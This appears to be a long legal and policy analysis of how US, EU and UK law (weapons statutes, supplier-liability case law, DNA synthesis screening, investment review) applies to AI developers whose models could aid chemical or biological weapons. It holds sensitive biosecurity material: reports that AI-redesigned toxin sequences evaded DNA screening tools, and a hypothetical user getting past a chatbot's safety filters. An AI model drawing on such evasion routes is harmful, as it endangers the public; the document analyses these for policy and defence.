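The US criminal code defines an organisation as a person other than an individual, so knowingly helping a lone attacker grow a pathogen doesn't fit the assistance clause of section 175. Prosecutors would have to charge the helper with aiding and abetting under 18 U.S.C. 2, which is harder to prove against a supplier. Knowingly helping a lone attacker make a nerve agent, however, violates section 229 directly. The two statutes differ in much the same way as the two treaties. The gap in section 175 is a problem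 for AI because a single person with little training is one of the users developers worry about most.

The Supreme Court has also limited what counts as a chemical weapons crime. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman had spread irritant chemicals on a car door, mailbox and doorknob to hurt her husband's lover, who suffered a minor thumb burn. The Court held that section 229 didn't cover such a local offence. Bullock and colleagues note that the Court thought the statute was about "acts of war, assassination, and terrorism". A chatbot that helps someone with a similar plan may have helped with an assault under state law, but probably not with a chemical weapons crime.

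*United States v. Le* (2018) shows how early the biological statute can apply. Cheng Le tried to buy the toxin ricin from an undercover FBI agent posing as a seller. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction for attempt, even though Le never got any ricin, and rejected the argument that the case was too local under *Bond*. A user who takes serious steps towards a toxin with a model's help could likewise be guilty of attempt before making anything. But Le's conviction depended on Le's own purpose, and a developer usually has a very different one, so neither case makes it much easier to convict the developer.

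### The ban on teaching weapons-making

Another federal crime looks closer to what a chatbot does. Under 18 U.S.C. 842(p), passed in 1999, no one may, with criminal intent, teach how to make an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction or distribute information about how to make one. The definition of such weapons includes chemical, biological and radiological ones, so the law covers a dirty bomb, which the export catch-alls seem to miss.

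Prosecutors can prove the crime by showing either that the teacher intended someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence, or that the teacher gave it to a particular person knowing that this person intended such a crime. The second route does not require the teacher to want the attack. It is probably the most useful one in federal law against a provider that keeps answering a user it knows to be dangerous.

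The statute requires a planned crime of violence, so it might not cover a user who only wants to stockpile a toxin. The information must also concern making or using the weapon. That would exclude help with writing a cover letter to a chemical supplier, though section 229 might still cover it. The statute also might not reach a developer that posts a model's weights for everyone, because such a developer normally has no particular recipient in mind.

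Intent to assist crime also weakens a free-speech defense. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the families of murder victims from suing the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. Few AI developers would have any reason to make such a concession.

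### What a supplier has to know

The word "knowingly" is usually the main obstacle to applying these statutes to the maker of a tool. Bullock and colleagues raise the argument that releasing a model useful for weapons development could amount to knowingly assisting that development. They call this use of the statutes novel and think it is unclear whether courts would accept it. They cite *Atchley v. AstraZeneca*, a 2022 appeals court decision about medical companies accused of indirectly funding terrorists, but the Supreme Court vacated that decision in June 2024.

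In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court refused to treat people who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers as members of the distillers' conspiracy. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug company that had sold a country doctor far more morphine than any legitimate practice could need. The company had encouraged the large orders. The Court also thought the type of goods mattered, because morphine is restricted and obviously open to abuse while sugar is not.

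*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) applied similar reasoning to technology companies. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies knew the group used their platforms and had done too little to remove it. The justices unanimously rejected the claim. They reasoned that the companies had offered the same service to everyone and had no real connection to the attack, and that failing to stop wrongdoers does not normally count as helping them.

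The court left one exception that prosecutors might use against an AI developer. It said that a company might be liable if it sold a terrorist group "such dangerous wares" that an attack was foreseeable. A model that can guide a beginner through making a known biological weapon is more dangerous than a social network. But the court was describing sales to the group itself, so even this exception seems to require a customer that the seller can identify.

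*Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) is closer to the case of a developer that knows some of its users are criminals. Mexico alleged that US gunmakers knew certain dealers were selling to traffickers and kept supplying them. The justices again ruled unanimously for the companies. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the gunmakers had aided, and it had shown at most that they were indifferent to what some dealers did. The appeal of some guns to cartels did not change the result, because many law-abiding people bought them too. An AI company could make the same argument about biology skills that serve thousands of medical researchers.

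The court went further in March 2026 in a copyright case, *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox, an internet provider, had continued to serve customers whom record companies repeatedly accused of piracy. The court held that Cox would be liable only if it had encouraged piracy or tailored its service to it, and that knowledge alone wasn't enough. Defence lawyers would certainly cite the case, but it interprets copyright law, whereas sections 229 and 842(p) make certain kinds of knowing help a crime.

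In criminal law, a person who believes that a fact is very likely true and deliberately avoids confirming it counts as knowing it. This is harder to prove than knowledge under the EAR, where awareness that the fact is highly probable can be enough. But a developer that closed its safety inbox after several credible warnings might meet even the criminal test.

### A warning about one user and a general risk

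Suppose a developer that hosts a chatbot receives an email from a user's sister. She attaches screenshots in which her brother, who works alone, describes a plan to poison commuters with a nerve agent. A safety employee checks the account, finds the same plan and tells a manager. The manager leaves the account open because it brings in a lot of money, and the model goes on to help the brother with production.

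A second developer has received no such warning. Its own tests show that its model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and it publishes that finding. It adds filters that stop most dangerous requests and releases the model to ten million people. One of them gets past the filters and uses the answers in a similar plot.

| Possible legal action | Developer warned about the brother | Developer aware of a general risk |
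| --- | --- | --- |
| Assisting a chemical weapons crime (section 229) | Strong case | Weak case |
| Distributing weapons information (section 842(p)) | Strong case | Very weak case |
| General aiding and abetting (section 2) | Uncertain | Very weak case |
| Court order (section 229D) | Likely, for that account | Unlikely |

The warned developer knows about a named person and a specific crime, and its computers generate each new answer after it has been warned. Twitter's position was quite different, because nobody had shown that it helped with the Istanbul attack. It would be a poor defence for the developer to say that the model answered automatically and no employee chose the words, since the manager decided to keep the service running for that user.

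If the brother were growing a pathogen instead, the assistance clause in section 175 would not apply because he works alone. Section 842(p) would still be available if he planned an attack. The general law on aiding and abetting would be less certain to apply. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court expressly left open the case of a gun shop owner who sells to a criminal while "knowing but not caring" how the buyer will use the gun, and the manager is in almost exactly that position.

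The warned developer can avoid nearly all of this liability by closing the account promptly. Answers the model gave before the warning don't count as knowing help, and if the brother returns under a false name, the developer doesn't know it is serving him. If the developer had released the model's weights openly and the brother had downloaded them a month before the email arrived, the developer would have nothing left to withhold from him. Calling the police might be wise, but US law doesn't generally require a bystander to do so.

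The second developer looks much more like the gunmakers. As under the export rules, its published finding doesn't show that it knew of any weapons project. Removing the filters would make its conduct worse, but it wouldn't show that knowledge either. None of these federal crimes covers a company that is merely reckless about who might use its product.

A prosecutor would have a better chance against the seller of a narrower product. If a company sold software whose only practical use was designing nerve agents, and sold it to anyone who paid, the software would be more like morphine than sugar. A firm that promoted an "uncensored" chemistry model to people who wanted to hurt someone would also be giving prosecutors evidence of its intent, even if the model had harmless uses such as helping students with homework.

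### Asking a court to stop a release

The government can sue for an order to stop prohibited conduct or preparation for it, rather than wait for a crime and then prosecute. Section 177 allows this for biological weapons and section 229D for chemical ones. These are civil cases, so the government doesn't have to prove its claims beyond a reasonable doubt. A judge could order the developer that ignored the sister's email to cut off the brother within days.

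Bullock and colleagues describe a much more ambitious use. If a court accepted that releasing a dangerous model was knowing assistance, or preparation for it, the Justice Department could sue to block one release after another, which would amount to a licensing system. They found no precedent for such a suit against a technology that someone else might misuse. The US regulations under the Chemical Weapons Convention would not help much either, because they restrict producing and importing certain chemicals and don't mention tools.

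The main problem remains even with the lower standard of proof. The government must still prove conduct that the weapons statutes prohibit, or preparation for it, and a developer who releases a model to the general public normally lacks the necessary knowledge. A judge would also have to consider the First Amendment before blocking publication of a model's weights.

Officials could get more from these laws by applying them to individual users. If an intelligence agency learns that a particular user is working on a weapon, it can tell the provider. The provider can then no longer claim to know only of a general risk, and it could face prosecution if it keeps helping. An is-informed letter from BIS works in a similar way, but the criminal statutes also cover users inside the United States. The agency would have to reveal enough to make the warning credible, which it may be reluctant to do if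 the information came from a secret source.

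## Pathogen rules and DNA orders: controlling the materials

An AI developer's criminal liability depends largely on what the developer knew about a user's plans, but pathogen rules apply regardless of what anyone was planning. A US laboratory that keeps a listed virus without registering breaks the law even if it only wants to develop a vaccine. Even a person who gets perfect instructions from a chatbot still has to obtain the organism, or the DNA to make it.

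### The Select Agent Program

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people and sickened 17 others. As Bullock and colleagues recount, Congress responded in 2002 by passing the law behind the Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run together.

A laboratory's registration covers only the agents it has named. The FBI checks everyone who will have access to them, and an approval lasts at most three years. The law excludes, among others, fugitives and people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. Before one laboratory sends an agent to another, a federal agency must authorise the transfer, and the recipient must already be registered for that agent.

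These rules protect existing stocks of pathogens well, but they were not designed for someone who can make a virus from scratch. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook in New York announced that they had made working poliovirus from synthetic genetic material. One of them said the work was meant as a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons without access to the real organism. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how the result changed the policy debate.

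### When DNA counts as a select agent

The programme covers some genetic material as well as living organisms. DNA or RNA that can directly produce an infectious form of a listed virus is a select agent, and so is genetic material that codes for a working form of a listed toxin. Both the company that makes such a sequence to order and its customer need federal authorisation.

Much of the genetic material related to listed agents falls outside this rule. When a federal advisory board reviewed the rules in 2006, they covered only the viral genomes that were easiest to turn into a virus, not those that needed substantial laboratory work first. Short fragments generally don't count either. In June 2006, a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to order a 78-letter piece of the smallpox genome, which is about 185,000 letters long, and had it delivered to a house in London. The piece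 was harmless, but the order showed how little some suppliers checked.

Export controls cover more of this material, including fragments that could make an organism more dangerous, but they don't apply to a sale between two Americans in the same state.

### Why a list of names misses redesigned sequences

Design software could propose a toxin that works like a listed one but has a substantially different sequence. The gene for it might still legally be a select agent, because the rules cover any genetic material that codes for a working form of the listed toxin. But the supplier might not recognise it, because screening software has traditionally looked for the closest match to each order among known sequences, which is a poor test of what an unfamiliar sequence does.

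Even the legal status of a virus can be unclear, because somebody has to decide how much it can change before it is no longer the listed virus. Congress tried to settle this for smallpox in 2004. It made unauthorised synthesis of the virus a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years and extended the ban to any derivative that shares more than 85% of the virus's gene sequence. Epstein and colleagues note that this wording arguably covers the virus used in the smallpox vaccine, so the advisory board recommended repealing it. Raising the percentage would protect vaccine makers but would also exclude more of the dangerous variants from the ban.

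Officials could instead define dangerous agents by what they do. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, studied this option in 2010 and found that nobody could yet predict from a genetic sequence whether an organism would cause disease. The select agent list therefore still consists of named organisms and toxins. The Biological Weapons Convention avoids this problem because it defines weapons by purpose, but a DNA supplier can't tell a customer's purpose from the sequence.

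*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, an October 2025 *Science* paper led by Microsoft researchers, tested four screening tools of the kind that DNA suppliers use. Wittmann, Horvitz and their colleagues used openly available AI software to propose more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, including toxins, and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through the tools. The tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences, and some did much worse than others.

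After the team worked with the toolmakers on a fix, the tools flagged an average of about 97% of the variants that the team judged most likely to still work. The test was done entirely on computers and nobody made the proteins, so some of the missed variants might have been harmless. But the testers knew which design software had produced the variants, and a supplier usually won't know that.

The fix shows that screening can keep up with design software if someone keeps testing and updating it. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that list-based policies may quickly become obsolete as AI makes it easier to generate sequences that evade screening.

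### From voluntary guidance to a funding condition

US suppliers began screening orders long before the government asked them to. The health department published its first guidance in 2010. It asked suppliers to screen double-stranded DNA for matches at least 200 letters long. The guidance was voluntary, but a 2015 review found that most suppliers followed it. In 2023, the department shortened the minimum match to 50 letters and added RNA. It also asked suppliers to look for any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, whether or not the organism is on a list.

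A supplier broke no law merely by not screening its orders. But it could be liable if it shipped a sequence that was itself a select agent to an unregistered customer, or exported a controlled sequence without a licence. That risk gave cautious suppliers a good reason to screen, but only for sequences the law already covered.

Under the Biden administration's 2024 screening framework, researchers with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that said they followed it. Suppliers could certify their own compliance. The agencies responsible for technical standards and stress tests had not produced them when President Trump revoked the order behind the framework.

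The purchasing rule was due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The order also aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

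The White House issued the replacement policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It still applies only to people and organisations that take federal research money, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit. They will have to buy from "Adherent Suppliers", which must check who their customers are and report flagged orders to the authorities. These suppliers must also screen every order of 50 letters or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

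The main improvement is that NIST will test both the screening software and the suppliers. It will also set the standards and maintain the list of worrying sequences. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will publish the list of approved suppliers in coordination with the agriculture department. NIST could respond to a new design tool by updating its sequence list and tests, which should be quicker than amending the select agent regulations.

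A university researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against it.

Under the policy, the source of a laboratory's money matters more than what it orders. Suppose a university laboratory with a federal grant and a start-up with only private investors want the same redesigned toxin gene. From October 2027, the university must use an approved supplier, whose software might flag the gene, while the start-up can use a supplier that doesn't screen at all. If the gene counts as a select agent, the start-up and its supplier are breaking the law, possibly without realising it.

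### Bills that would cover every supplier

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill in January 2026 that would close this gap. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require the Commerce Secretary to write regulations on the security of DNA synthesis. Suppliers would have to screen orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). A second bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, is before the House. NTI wants Congress to combine the two early in the next session and to have NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences.

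A rival House bill, H.R. 3029, would support voluntary standards instead. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes this as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". Better standards would help suppliers that already want to screen, but they would not stop others from saving money by not screening, which is the main problem with the present system.

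The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an obvious interest in a rule that puts the duty on somebody else. Leaders of US companies that make synthetic DNA also signed, which is more telling because they would bear the cost. They also have commercial reasons to support the rule, because firms that screen currently compete with firms that don't. Mehta and Hopkins warn that a badly written rule could protect large suppliers from competition, since they can absorb the costs of regulation more easily than small ones.

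States have done little. A 2022 California law requires one public university system to adopt guidance on buying from suppliers with safeguards, and asks another to do so. A Maryland bill that would have fined uncertified suppliers up to $1,000 a day failed in 2021, after an industry group argued that the matter needed federal regulation.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would go further than US policy. Any business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU would have to screen orders and check that customers have a legitimate use for worrying sequences, regardless of who funds the research. The act would also cover benchtop synthesisers, which let laboratories make their own DNA. National authorities would audit suppliers, and penalties could reach 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Mehta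 and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027.

The *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, published by the British science department (DSIT) in October 2024, is voluntary. Under it, suppliers should verify every customer's identity and have customers update their information every 18 months. Suppliers and customers should both keep records of worrying orders for at least three years. But the guidance defines a worrying sequence partly by how closely it matches an agent that UK law already regulates, so a redesigned sequence with no close match could fall outside the definition even if it worked.

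| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main measure | Federal policy, November 2026 | Proposed Biotech Act | Government guidance, October 2024 |
| Legal force | Condition of federal research funding | Binding if adopted | Voluntary |
| Privately funded buyers | Not covered | Covered | Covered by the advice |
| Main penalty | Loss of funding; fraud liability | Up to 5% of a supplier's worldwide revenue | None in the guidance |

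US rules can influence suppliers elsewhere because American buyers account for about 30–40% of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide. Mehta and Hopkins think US regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, since foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to sell to Americans. That estimate fits the Senate bill better than the November policy, which lets foreign suppliers sell to privately funded American customers without screening. China has no national screening policy, but major suppliers such as BGI belong to an international industry group whose members commit to screening.

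### Does the health department already have the power?

Congress may not need to pass a new law. A provision of the 2002 statute, 42 U.S.C. 262a(b), requires the health department to establish "safeguard and security measures to prevent access" to listed agents for terrorism or other crimes. The legal scholar Braden Leach argued in 2023 that this wording already lets the department require every DNA supplier to screen its orders. Bullock and colleagues considered whether the argument could extend to AI models. If a model helps criminals make a listed agent, the department might say that controlling the model is also a measure to prevent access.

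The argument is strongest when the order is itself a select agent. The supplier would be transferring something the department already regulates, and requiring suppliers to check for it is an ordinary security measure. The argument is weaker for fragments, which give a customer access to a listed agent only after more work. It fails for a new, unlisted pathogen, because the provision concerns only listed agents. The department can add agents to the list and must review it at least every two years, but it can't list a design that nobody has seen.

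An AI model is even further from the text, because it contains no virus and most people who use a biological model are doing legitimate research. Bullock and colleagues think the department might be able to supervise specialised models for tasks such as drug discovery and gene editing, but that it lacks the resources and expertise to regulate general AI models. They expect that courts would reject an AI licensing system based on this provision alone.

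In practice, the department has used the provision only to set procedures for transferring agents between laboratories. The statute's layout is one likely reason. The provision appears under the heading "Regulation of transfers of listed agents and toxins", and other subsections deal with possession, use and the security duties of registered laboratories. A judge can use a heading to interpret unclear words, though not to override clear ones. Since *Loper Bright*, the department can't expect a judge to defer to its reading, and it lacks the exemption from ordinary judicial review that protects BIS's export rules.

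The department's earlier choices probably matter too. In 2007 the government set up a working group on screening, which preferred voluntary guidelines because officials could update them as the science changed and wouldn't need to build a new regulatory system. After years of asking suppliers to screen, the department would have had to explain any claim that it could have ordered them to all along. It hasn't been entirely consistent, though. Its preparedness office suggested in 2022 that the select agent law might let it make rules against new synthetic pathogens, but the guidance it issued the next year was still voluntary.

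Leach's reading seems good enough to support a modest rule. The department could require suppliers to check whether an order is for a select agent or a substantial part of one, even when the buyer has no federal funding. Suppliers that follow the industry's standards already do this, so they would have little reason to sue. A wider rule on AI-designed sequences, or on the models themselves, needs new legislation.

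### Are controls on materials the stronger safeguard?

DNA screening works the same way whichever AI model someone used, so it covers a person in Ohio who runs an open-weight model at home, whom export law barely reaches. A supplier also has a much easier decision than an AI company, because it judges a particular sequence and customer, while the AI company has to judge what a stranger might do with an explanation. Mehta and Hopkins call DNA synthesis the key point for stopping misuse, because it is where a digital design becomes physical material.

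Batalis points out that safeguards on AI models prevent only some biological risks, but she would keep them as part of a larger set.

Benchtop synthesisers are the most obvious weakness, since a laboratory that owns one doesn't need to order DNA from a supplier. The November policy deals with this better than the 2024 framework did, because new machines must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. But the policy doesn't apply to machines that laboratories already own, and only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers these older machines a continuing risk, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science*'s reporting. She adds that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it.

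Suppliers that don't screen are a weakness as long as customers can find them. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set goals for the field for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify worrying sequences in realistic tests. Even if the field met the first goal, up to a fifth of suppliers might not be screening fully. Monrad et al. therefore also want policies and public statements to leave a bad actor unsure which suppliers those are.

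Cost explains some of the gap. Synthetic DNA keeps getting cheaper, but expert review of flagged orders does not, so screening takes up a growing share of the price. Two non-profit projects, SecureDNA and the Common Mechanism, offer free screening software, which should help small suppliers with everything except the expert review. NIST's work under the new policy depends on available government funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that it will get enough to do so much work in a short time.

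How much these weaknesses matter depends on who wants the weapon. A state programme can buy its own machines and may already have collections of pathogens, so DNA screening would hardly slow it down. A lone person with a chatbot and little laboratory experience is much more likely to need a commercial supplier. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the new policy leaves some key terms vague but still expects it to make misuse harder. He hopes it will lead suppliers to screen all customers, which would make dangerous sequences harder for skilled individuals to get.

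How well material controls work depends partly on the kind of AI model used. They work against chatbots that explain how to make a known agent, because the buyer still has to order a recognisable sequence. They work less well against design tools, because the output of these tools could weaken the screening itself, according to the *Science* study. Screeners need early access to new design tools so that they can test their software against them, but neither the select agent rules nor the November policy's duties on suppliers require toolmakers to provide it.

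## What foreign investment review can and cannot stop

A state weapons programme could try to get an American AI model's weights, or the knowledge of the engineers who trained it, by buying part of the company that developed the model. CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investment, can stop such a purchase without proving that the buyer has done anything wrong or plans to. But it can act only on deals that involve a foreign investor.

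### Which deals CFIUS can review

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of a US business, whatever the business makes. It can review a non-controlling stake only if the business makes "critical technologies", runs critical infrastructure or holds sensitive personal data. The stake must also give the investor access to non-public technical information, a seat or observer's place on the board, or a role in important decisions about that technology, infrastructure or data. For example, state investment funds from Singapore and Qatar joined Anthropic's funding round in September 2025. If they received only shares and a right to profits, CFIUS could not review their investments.

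Most CFIUS filings are voluntary. Companies file because clearance normally protects a deal from later review, while CFIUS can investigate an unreported deal years after it closes. In 2024 it opened inquiries into 76 such deals and requested filings for 12 of them, according to Compute Law Blog.

A full review takes up to 45 days, and an investigation can add another 45. If officials find a risk, they can negotiate a mitigation agreement with the companies, which sets conditions on the deal. If no conditions would be enough, the companies usually abandon the deal. If they don't, the case goes to the president, who has 15 days to decide and can block the deal or, if it has already closed, order the buyer to sell.

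The president needs "credible evidence" that the foreign owner might take action that threatens national security, and must find that most other laws are inadequate to deal with the threat. Courts can't review those findings, but they can require a fair procedure. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned wind-farm company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. The "credible evidence" standard concerns what an owner might do, so it is much easier to meet than the weapons statutes' requirement of knowledge.

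### When companies have to file

The parties to a deal must file in two situations. The first is when a foreign company in which a foreign government holds a substantial interest makes a large investment in a US business in one of the three sensitive categories. The second, under eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, is when the US business makes, designs, tests or develops a critical technology that it would need US authorisation to export to the investor. The parties must file at least 30 days before the deal closes.

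The government adopted this export test in 2020. Cooley's *CFIUS Final Rule Leverages Export Control Principles* (2020) explains that the result depends on whether the company would need permission to send its technology to that particular buyer, even if nobody plans to send anything. The test replaced one based on industry codes, which are a poor indicator of whether a product is dangerous.

The definition of critical technologies relies on lists that other agencies maintain. According to Steptoe's *Proposed CFIUS Rule Would Change and Clarify CFIUS Mandatory Filing Requirements*, it covers everything on the ITAR's munitions list and those items on the dual-use list that BIS controls under multilateral agreements or for reasons of regional stability or surreptitious listening. *CFIUS to Review More Investments in Technology, Infrastructure, and Data Companies* also lists nuclear technology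 covered by Part 810, everything on the select agent list, and any "emerging and foundational technologies" controlled under section 1758 of the 2018 export control statute.

AI models are not a separate category of critical technology. An unlisted model doesn't become a critical technology just because the catch-all export controls would apply if it were being exported to a weapons programme.

### What the loss of the model-weights entry changed

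When BIS deleted ECCN 4E091, its list entry for model weights, it removed the clearest basis for treating a leading AI developer as a maker of critical technologies. BIS had listed the weights for reasons of regional stability and required a licence to export them to any destination, so on paper a foreign investor who wanted a board seat at a developer with covered weights would usually have had to file for investment review.

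This applied even to some friendly investors. A Japanese company that met BIS's security conditions could have received covered weights under a licence exception. But CFIUS considers only three licence exceptions when it decides whether a filing is mandatory, and that one wasn't among them, so the company would still have had to file before taking a board seat.

The deletion affects CFIUS's power over minority stakes as well as mandatory filing, because that power also depends on the business falling into a sensitive category. If a developer has no other critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive data, a foreign investor can now take a small stake and a board seat, and CFIUS has no power to object. However, many software companies make encryption products on the control list, which can keep them in a sensitive category. The mandatory filing rule exempts encryption products that qualify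 for a particular licence exception, so those companies may not have to file. CFIUS still has power over a purchase of the whole company, whether or not the business is in a sensitive category.

The June 2026 order to Anthropic may have briefly restored the missing coverage. Commerce Secretary Lutnick relied on 50 U.S.C. 4817, where section 1758 is codified. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were therefore arguably critical technologies for the 18 days before he withdrew the order. CFIUS usually fixes a technology's status on the day the parties sign a binding agreement, so an investor who signed in that period might have had to file even after the order ended. This argument depends on the order being valid, and Lutnick may have skipped the process for identifying emerging technologies.

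BIS could restore coverage more securely with a new list entry based on what models can do. A temporary entry under ECCN 0Y521, which Mayer Brown suggested for other reasons, would probably be enough, since BIS controls items in that category for regional stability.

### Firms that work with listed pathogens

Biotechnology companies are more likely to have to file. Suppose a US vaccine company produces small amounts of ricin to test an antidote, and a German company offers to buy 10% of it and take a board seat. Exporting ricin to Germany needs a licence, so the parties must file. If the vaccine company worked only with a listed virus that it could export to Germany without a licence, the parties would have to file for a Chinese investor but not for a German one.

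A filing can also be mandatory because of who owns the investor. In one of the regulation's examples, the buyer comes from a country that needs no licence, but the filing is mandatory because a citizen of a country that does need one owns 25% of the buyer's voting shares. A Chinese shareholder with a quarter of the German company would therefore make the filing mandatory.

An investment fund run by Americans can be exempt even if some of its money is foreign. But if a foreign partner in the fund gets access to a company's non-public technical information, that partner's indirect stake may need its own filing, however small it is.

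These rules can produce odd results for AI. If the vaccine company trained a small model only on its secret ricin production records, the weights would probably count as controlled technology, and therefore critical technology. A general chatbot that could explain far more about many toxins would not count. The vaccine company would then have a duty to file, even though the larger company behind the chatbot may have none.

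### American money in foreign AI companies

The United States also restricts American investment abroad. An American investor can bring a foreign developer contacts, management help and credibility with other investors as well as money. President Biden ordered controls on such investments in August 2023, and the U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) put them into effect on 2 January 2025 as 31 CFR Part 850. They cover investments in companies linked to China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

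Part 850 partly relies on the amount of computing used to train a model. As LexBlog reported, the thresholds are:

| Model the foreign company develops | Effect on a US investor |
| --- | --- |
| Trained with more than 10^23 operations | Must notify the Treasury |
| Trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Banned |
| Trained with more than 10^25 operations | Banned |

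Investments in AI meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use are banned regardless of how much compute was used in training. Even under the lower threshold for biological data, a model would need about 50 times as much training compute as the generous estimate for RoseTTAFold before investment in it was banned. RoseTTAFold would also fall well below the threshold for notifying the Treasury.

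The U.S. outbound investment programme has been small so far. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) counts about 100 notifications in roughly 21 months, covering both chips and AI. That number doesn't measure how many banned investments Americans would have made without the programme.

### The COINS Act and the October proposal

Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis in the defence authorisation act signed on 18 December 2025, which added the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act) to the Defense Production Act as a new part. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) notes that the COINS Act did not immediately change the existing rules but required the Treasury to write new ones. The programme will lapse after seven years unless Congress renews it, according to *COINS Act* (2026),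 an article on Military.com.

The COINS Act extended the Treasury's oversight of outbound investment beyond China to other countries. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) lists Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, plus Venezuela while Nicolás Maduro remained in power. The Treasury's proposed rules, released on 22 October 2026, omit Venezuela.

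The proposal would drop the computing thresholds and ban US investors from investing in a covered company that develops any AI system, which the Treasury now calls a "super intelligence system". Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) explains that the technology is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models. The new definition also covers industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones. It would solve the problem of small biological models, but only by banning investment in many companies that have nothing to do with weapons.

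Biotechnology would also become a banned sector. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), the ban would cover companies that use biological systems to produce or modify agents on the select agent, ITAR or EAR lists. It would also cover "novel agents or toxins" that can cause death or disease. This category suits AI-designed weapons better than a list of named agents, because a new agent could qualify before regulators knew it existed. The ban would also extend to vaccines, other medicines and biofuels.

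Wiley's *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) quotes "the proliferation of biological weapons" as one of the risks the Treasury gave for including biotechnology in the proposed rule, along with brain-computer interfaces and dependence on foreign supply chains.

Treasury's proposed rule has large exclusions. It would apply only above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, such as stock purchases, according to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026). It would also exclude the licensing deals through which big drug companies work with Chinese partners, according to *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* (Liu, 2026). Public comments are due on 7 December 2026 and the final rule is due by 13 March 2027. Until then, Part 850 and its thresholds remain the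 law.

Investors and start-ups can also restructure to avoid the rules. The US firm Benchmark Capital invested in Manus AI, a Chinese start-up that moved its legal home to Singapore. Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing the investment. The proposal would consider where a company mainly does business and whether a Chinese person can direct its management, so moving its legal home would be a much less effective way to avoid the rules.

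None of this stops a Chinese developer from building a dangerous model with Chinese money. The outbound rules keep American expertise out of such a project and can make it a little harder to finance, but they don't affect what happens once the model exists.

### The British and European systems

The United Kingdom relies less on export lists. Its National Security and Investment Act, which took effect in January 2022, requires a buyer to get approval before taking more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company in certain sensitive sectors, including AI and synthetic biology. A deal that closes without the required approval is void. The requirement applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones.

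The 2021 regulations define synthetic biology broadly, as applying engineering principles to biology to design or make things that don't exist in nature. A company that designs new proteins with AI could easily fall under that definition, even if none of its products appears on an export list. The regulations limited the AI sector to AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics and for cybersecurity, so a developer wouldn't be covered just because its model was good at chemistry. Ministers can still "call in" a deal outside the mandatory sectors if they see a security risk.

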